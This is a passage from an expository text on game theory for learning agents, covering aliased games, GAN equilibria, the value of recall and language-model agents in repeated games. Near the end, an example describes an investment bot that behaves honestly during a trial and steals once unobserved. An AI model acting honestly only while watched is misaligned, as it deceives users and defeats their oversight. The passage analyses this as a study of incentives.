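| Bounded memory | not guaranteed | best response within the memory, or more memory | the most that memory could add |
| Language models | depends on the game and the transcript | high payoff against likely opponents | whether a trained opponent can exploit them |

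### Agents that cannot mix

Q-learning and its neural version, the deep Q-network, learn deterministic policies. This restriction doesn't lower the best payoff an agent can achieve if it sees the state and its opponents use fixed memoryless policies.

It can lose a lot against opponents who adapt. In the aliased game, a Row that can only play "always U" or "always D" cannot keep Column's payoff below 1, and a Column that can only play "always L" or "always R" cannot guarantee itself more than 0. The gap between what Column can guarantee and what Row can hold it to therefore grows from 1/4 to 1. If both players can draw a policy at random before each trip, both amounts are 1/2 and the gap disappears.

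Some games don't require mixing. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* describes a deterministic strategy with which the first player always wins 3×3 Dark Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite edges without seeing each other's pieces. The researchers checked the strategy against an opponent who picks moves uniformly at random, and it wins with probability exactly 1. Since that opponent could play any sequence of moves, no opponent can beat the strategy.

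In the "abrupt" version, a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn. The first player's equilibrium payoff is then about 0.38, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The game has no chance events, so two deterministic policies would produce the same result every time, and no single game can end with a payoff of 0.38. At least one player must therefore randomize in any equilibrium.

The experiments fit this pattern. With deep Q-networks as its best-response learners, PSRO found exact equilibria in some runs of ordinary Dark Hex but did poorly in the abrupt version and in two forms of noughts and crosses with hidden moves. PSRO can mix by drawing policies from its population, but it needs enough good ones to draw from.

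### Forced exploration and broken actuators

A discounted game with these limitations still has an equilibrium, because the limitations don't tie an agent's choice in one state to its choices in other states.

Suppose both players in the three-state game can see the state but must pick a random action 10% of the time. Each can play its preferred action with probability at most 0.95. Column plays the side it has reached with probability 0.95, and Row matches it by mistake with probability 0.05, so Row loses an average of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 per trip instead of nothing. The equilibrium moves slightly, and neither player can improve on it.

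A learner can find such an equilibrium without a description of its own fault. If a robot's left wheel slips, its rewards already reflect the slipping, so the robot learns the values of what its commands actually do.

However, forcing both aliased players to explore does not give the game an equilibrium, because when each must give every action a probability of at least 0.05, Row can hold Column to 0.4525 and Column can guarantee itself only 0.25.

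### Aliasing and shared weights

A policy network can have the same problem as Column when one setting controls several decisions in the same run, the agent gains by moving those decisions together to an extreme, and an opponent gains by countering whichever extreme the agent chooses. The setting may be a single probability, as for Column, or a weight that affects many states.

Aliasing is often partial in practice. Suppose that whenever Column reaches sL or sR, a sensor tells it which one with probability k and otherwise shows the same blank reading as in s₀. Column always plays the correct side when the sensor works, and plays L with probability q when it sees a blank. The payment per trip becomes

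k[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] + (1 − k)[pq² + (1 − p)(1 − q)²].

The second derivative in q is 2(1 − k), which is positive for every k below 1. Even a sensor that works 99% of the time leaves the game without an exact equilibrium, but the problem becomes much smaller:

| Sensor works | Column can guarantee | Row can hold Column to | Smallest possible sum of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
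| 50% of the time | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 0.475 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 99% | 0.4975 | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| always | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The size of the gap therefore matters more to a designer than a count of missing equilibria, in which the first and fourth rows would look the same.

Watching whether the learners settle doesn't reveal the gap either. With equal learning rates, gradient play still spirals away from p = q = 1/2 at every k below 1, though at k = 0.99 the distance grows by only about 3% per turn, compared with 38-fold when the sensor never works. At k = 0.99, an entropy bonus of τ = 0.005, in the units used earlier for smoothing, is enough to stop the spiral and give the smoothed game an equilibrium at the centre, where Column earns 0.4975. With no sensor, τ must be 0.5, and Column then earns only half of what a lottery could guarantee it. Smoothing is therefore a reasonable remedy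 for mild aliasing but a poor one for severe aliasing.

The designer can test for the underlying problem by holding the opponents' policies fixed and comparing a randomized policy with two others, one on each side of it. If the outer policies earn more on average, the payoff curves upwards, and the agent may do better to commit to one side than to mix. For example, against p = 1/2 in the original aliased game, Column earns 0.25 at q = 0.5 and 0.29 at both q = 0.3 and q = 0.7. An upward curve is only a warning sign, because some games that have one, including all team games, still have an equilibrium.

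### Training games without an equilibrium

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are an example from engineering practice. A GAN consists of two neural networks in a zero-sum game. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as pictures of faces, and the discriminator is trained to tell them from real data. In one common version, the Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator scores every sample and is trained to maximize the average score of real samples minus that of generated ones. The generator is trained to reduce this difference.

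If the generator can reproduce the data exactly, the game has an equilibrium in which the discriminator gives every input the same score. But designers usually restrict the generator to make training more stable, and a restricted generator may be unable to match the data. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, proved that several standard versions of the game can lack an equilibrium in this case.

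The theorem covers data that follow a bell curve wider than any the generator can produce. Suppose the real data are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and the generator can produce bell curves with any centre but a standard deviation of at most 1. The discriminator can use any scoring function whose slope never exceeds 1.

1. The generator's closest imitation is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.
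2. Real samples tend to lie further out, so the discriminator's best reply is to score each sample by its distance from 0. Real samples then average about 1.6 and generated ones about 0.8.
3. Against this discriminator, the generator does better by shifting its whole curve sideways. Centred on 3, its samples average about 3.0, although they are now a much worse imitation.
4. The discriminator will then want a different scoring function, so the two networks have not reached an equilibrium.

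This version has an equilibrium if the generator's curve is too wide instead of too narrow. The discriminator rewards samples close to 0, so staying centred and as narrow as possible is a best response for the generator. The direction of the generator's limitation matters here, much as the sign of the payoffs does in the aliased game.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained three types of GAN on two image collections, handwritten digits and celebrity faces. After 200,000 generator updates, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. If training had reached a local equilibrium, the generator could not have improved its objective. In all six experiments the objective improved rapidly, while the images lost their quality completely.

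These results show that training had not ended at a local equilibrium, though one may have existed. They also show that a pair of networks can produce good pictures without being in equilibrium. Diffusion models have since replaced GANs for most image generation, but freezing one opponent and measuring how much the other gains still works as a test for any trained pair.

Farnia and Ozdaglar's alternative goal, proximal equilibrium, accounts for the order of moves. It evaluates the generator after the discriminator has had a chance to improve its reply, with a penalty for moving far from its current policy. Without the penalty, this amounts to one player committing first and the other replying. In the aliased game, Column would earn 1/2 if Row committed first and 1/4 if Column did. Such a solution always exists in zero-sum games with compact policy spaces and continuous payoffs. It suits training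 in which one network adapts much faster than the other.

### Trained game players

Recent experiments on board and dice games instead measure how close deep learners come to an equilibrium that is known to exist. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* compares seven algorithms on five two-player zero-sum games with 6 to 27 million distinguishable situations each. The researchers did 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each, using networks with three layers of 512 units. They then computed exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against the trained networks.

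Overall, ordinary policy-gradient methods had lower exploitability than the more specialized methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or counterfactual regret minimization. The policy-gradient methods worked best with entropy bonuses between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Poor settings may therefore partly explain earlier reports that such methods fail in these games.

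The networks were still exploitable. In a check on one of the best methods, approximate exploitability after 10 million steps was about 0.14 in hidden-move noughts and crosses and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. The best solvers that store a separate entry for every situation reached about 0.0004 and 0.0006. Both games have equilibria, so the networks' remaining exploitability cannot be evidence that no equilibrium exists. Preliminary runs suggested that more training might reduce it.

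This kind of exploitability can arise because a network has not learned the best policy it can represent, because it is too limited to represent a better one, or both. A designer can separate these causes by training an exploiter with the same architecture and inputs as the original player. If this exploiter gains, the networks are not in a restricted equilibrium, but if it gains nothing while a perfect opponent gains a lot, they may be close to one.

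*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of how easily each policy could be exploited. The researchers froze the policy and trained a new agent against it until the agent stopped improving. The policy trained in a single-player setting was easier to exploit than almost all those trained in two-player settings, including the policies from PSRO and from league training, which uses a varied group of opponents. This is consistent with PSRO's poor results in the larger comparison, where its competitors were well-tuned agents that had also learned by playing against themselves.

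Matches against a fixed set of opponents are a weaker test. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they can reward a brittle agent that has found those opponents' particular flaws but is easy to exploit itself.

### Poker programs and the value of recall

Poker programs are designed to forget some of a hand's history because they have room for only a fixed number of distinctions. Tewolde and colleagues explain that forgetting unimportant parts of the past lets a program represent the present situation in more detail. The success of such programs does not show that the simplified game had an equilibrium.

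Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure what forgetting costs. Their value of recall is the ratio

(player's payoff with perfect recall) / (player's payoff without it).

Here, a player with perfect recall remembers everything they once knew or did but learns nothing new. In one example, a forgetful player earns 2/3. Perfect recall raises the payoff to 3/2, so the value of recall, which is the ratio of the two payoffs, is 9/4. If the player could also see a hidden chance event, the payoff would be 2, but the extra 1/2 would come from new information, not memory.

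When a game has one player who plays optimally, recall can help only if the player meets the same decision repeatedly without noticing or if the game has chance events. Otherwise, a deterministic plan does as well as one that uses memory.

#### Repeated decisions

For each outcome, Berker and colleagues calculate α, the highest probability with which a player can reach it while using the same action probabilities on every visit. Suppose a player must choose L twice and then R twice, and cannot tell the four decisions apart. Playing each with probability 1/2 succeeds with probability α = (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. With memory the player always succeeds, so the value of recall is 16. In general, if there are no chance events, the value of recall is at most

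(highest payoff) / (highest value of α × payoff over all outcomes).

For the absentminded driver, leaving at the second exit has a payoff of 4 and α = 1/4, while driving past both exits has a payoff of 1 and α = 1. The bound is therefore 4/1 = 4. The true ratio is 3, since a driver with memory earns 4 and a forgetful one earns 4/3.

#### Chance events

Suppose chance picks one of n colours with equal probability, and the player sees it once but must name it twice. A player with memory always succeeds, while a forgetful player can get the first answer right but has to guess the second, and so succeeds with probability 1/n. The value of recall, which is the ratio of these two success probabilities, is therefore n.

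The general bound uses a branching factor β, which roughly counts the sequences of chance events that could matter. When both features are present, the value of recall is at most the largest β divided by the smallest α. Computing the exact value of recall is NP-hard, but a designer can calculate α and β from the structure of the game without solving it, and so can sometimes rule out extra memory as not worth adding.

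### When to add memory and when to store a draw

Column in the aliased game could use either remedy. Two games from earlier show when the choice matters:

| Payoff | New randomness at each decision | Stored draw | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absentminded driver | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Painting three linked rooms | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Column's guarantee, if Row cannot react within a trip | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

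Nobody is trying to predict the driver or the painter, so a stored draw cannot raise their payoff and they need memory. Column needs to be consistent within a trip and unpredictable beforehand, and a stored draw achieves both. If Row keeps to a fixed p, Column needs neither memory nor a stored draw, because always playing the side Row favours does as well as any player with memory could.

When the draw and memory both work, the draw usually requires less storage and learning. Choosing among N policies takes about log₂ N bits, which the agent stores once and never updates. An agent that remembers its last k two-way choices needs k bits, and it may also have to learn what to do after each of 2ᵏ histories. But with memory, Column doesn't need a signal that a new trip has begun.

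Adding memory in the right places is also difficult. Berker and colleagues prove that choosing how to use a limited amount of extra memory is NP-hard, even with only one player and a machine that instantly reports the best payoff each choice allows.

Extra memory can even hurt an agent that looks only for local improvements. In another of their examples, a forgetful player's only locally stable policy earns 1. With perfect recall, the player can still earn 1 but can also get stuck at a policy that earns almost nothing, because escaping would require changing two decisions together. Poker researchers found a related problem in two-player zero-sum games, where a more detailed abstraction sometimes produced a worse strategy for the full game. A designer who adds memory should therefore test the retrained agent instead of assuming it has improved.

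### Language-model agents

A language model playing a repeated game usually has a transcript of earlier rounds, so its limitations depend partly on what the transcript includes. If Column were a language model that could read its own last move, it could tell sL from sR. If the designer replaced the transcript with a running average of Column's earnings, the two states would be aliased again. Column could also store the result of a random draw by writing "L for this trip" in its notes.

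Experiments show that the form of an agent's record of past play affects how it acts. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) tested GPT-4o agents in a repeated game where each agent picks a route through a shared network. It varied how much agents saw of others' actions, whether they saw payoffs or regrets, and whether their history was full or summarized. Play was generally steadiest and closest to equilibrium when agents saw a summarized history, regrets instead of payoffs, and only their own actions. Agents that saw regrets tended to keep to routes where their regret had been low. More information could therefore make play less stable, at least for this older model on one type of network.

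In the repeated prisoner's dilemma tests in *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), penalties generally fell over the rounds for Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, which suggests growing cooperation, while other models varied more from round to round. Newer models have since replaced all three. Falling penalties also do not show whether an agent was playing a best response, since an agent that cooperates with a partner that always cooperates gets low penalties but would get even lower ones by defecting.

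Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, gives conditions under which play approaches an equilibrium without special training. The agents must learn to predict their opponents' actions from past play, and their replies must become nearly optimal in the situations that arise in play. Their initial beliefs must give some weight to the opponents' true strategies. The agents need not choose the best action every time. In Kang's model, an agent samples a guess about its opponents from its current beliefs and replies to that guess.

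Kang tested three versions of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in self-play on five repeated games:

- The base version chose actions without a special procedure.
- A short-sighted version predicted the opponent's next action and replied to it.
- The full version sampled a guess about the opponent's whole strategy and compared plans for the rest of the game.

The theory predicts that the short-sighted version will often find an equilibrium of the single-round game, but that only the full version will sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards. Kang reports that the simulations confirmed this, including when agents had to learn their own payoffs from noisy results.

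The theorem does not cover games like the aliased one. It requires at least one player to have a single action that, even after the others reply as well as they can, earns as much as the others could limit that player to by mixing. The four corners of the aliased game have the same payoffs as matching pennies with a prize of 1. In matching pennies, neither player meets the requirement, because any fixed action earns 0 once the opponent replies, while an opponent who mixes can limit the player only to 1/2.

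None of these three studies measured how often equilibria are missing for language-model agents. A designer who cannot rely on an equilibrium can still measure the agent's average payoff against likely opponents, then train an opponent to exploit it. The opponents in these tests should be able to adapt. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that the more an agent exploits patterns in others' past behaviour, the faster those others will change their behaviour.

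### When a limitation helps the agent that has it

In a zero-sum or team game, an agent can never gain from having fewer policies. Bowling and Veloso note that this is not true in general, citing Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet's 1989 paper subtitled "The tyranny of the weak".

Their example is the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people choose concerts separately. Row earns 2 if both choose Bach and 1 if both choose Stravinsky. Column's payoffs are the other way round, and both earn nothing if they choose different concerts. In the mixed equilibrium, each earns only 2/3 on average. If Row can only choose Bach, Column's best reply is Bach, and Row earns 2.

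Each designer may therefore want to limit its own agent. Suppose that two unlimited agents would end up in the mixed equilibrium. The designers then face this game, with Row's payoff first:

| | Column unlimited | Column can only choose Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Row unlimited | 2/3, 2/3 | 1, 2 |
| Row can only choose Bach | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each designer wants to be the only one to impose a limit. If they choose independently and play the mixed equilibrium of this new game, each limits its agent with probability 4/7. Both impose limits about a third of the time, and then both agents earn nothing.

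Forgetting can similarly help an agent by making it more trustworthy. In an example from Berker and colleagues, Alice can entrust a small sum to an investment bot after a free trial. If the bot cheats during the trial, she finds out and keeps her money, but if it cheats later, it takes everything. The bot earns c by behaving honestly throughout, s by stealing after the trial, and nothing if Alice catches it during the trial. Whenever s is greater than c, a bot with memory behaves well in the trial and steals afterwards, so Alice refuses to deal with it.

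A bot that cannot tell the trial from the real investment must cheat with the same probability d in both. It expects

(1 − d)²c + (1 − d)ds.

When s is between c and 2c, this is highest at d = 0, so the forgetful bot never cheats. Alice can trust it, and both do better than they would if it had memory. Berker and colleagues prove that in games of this kind, giving one player perfect recall can make both players lose almost their entire payoff. But the forgetful bot gains only if Alice can verify that it forgets.
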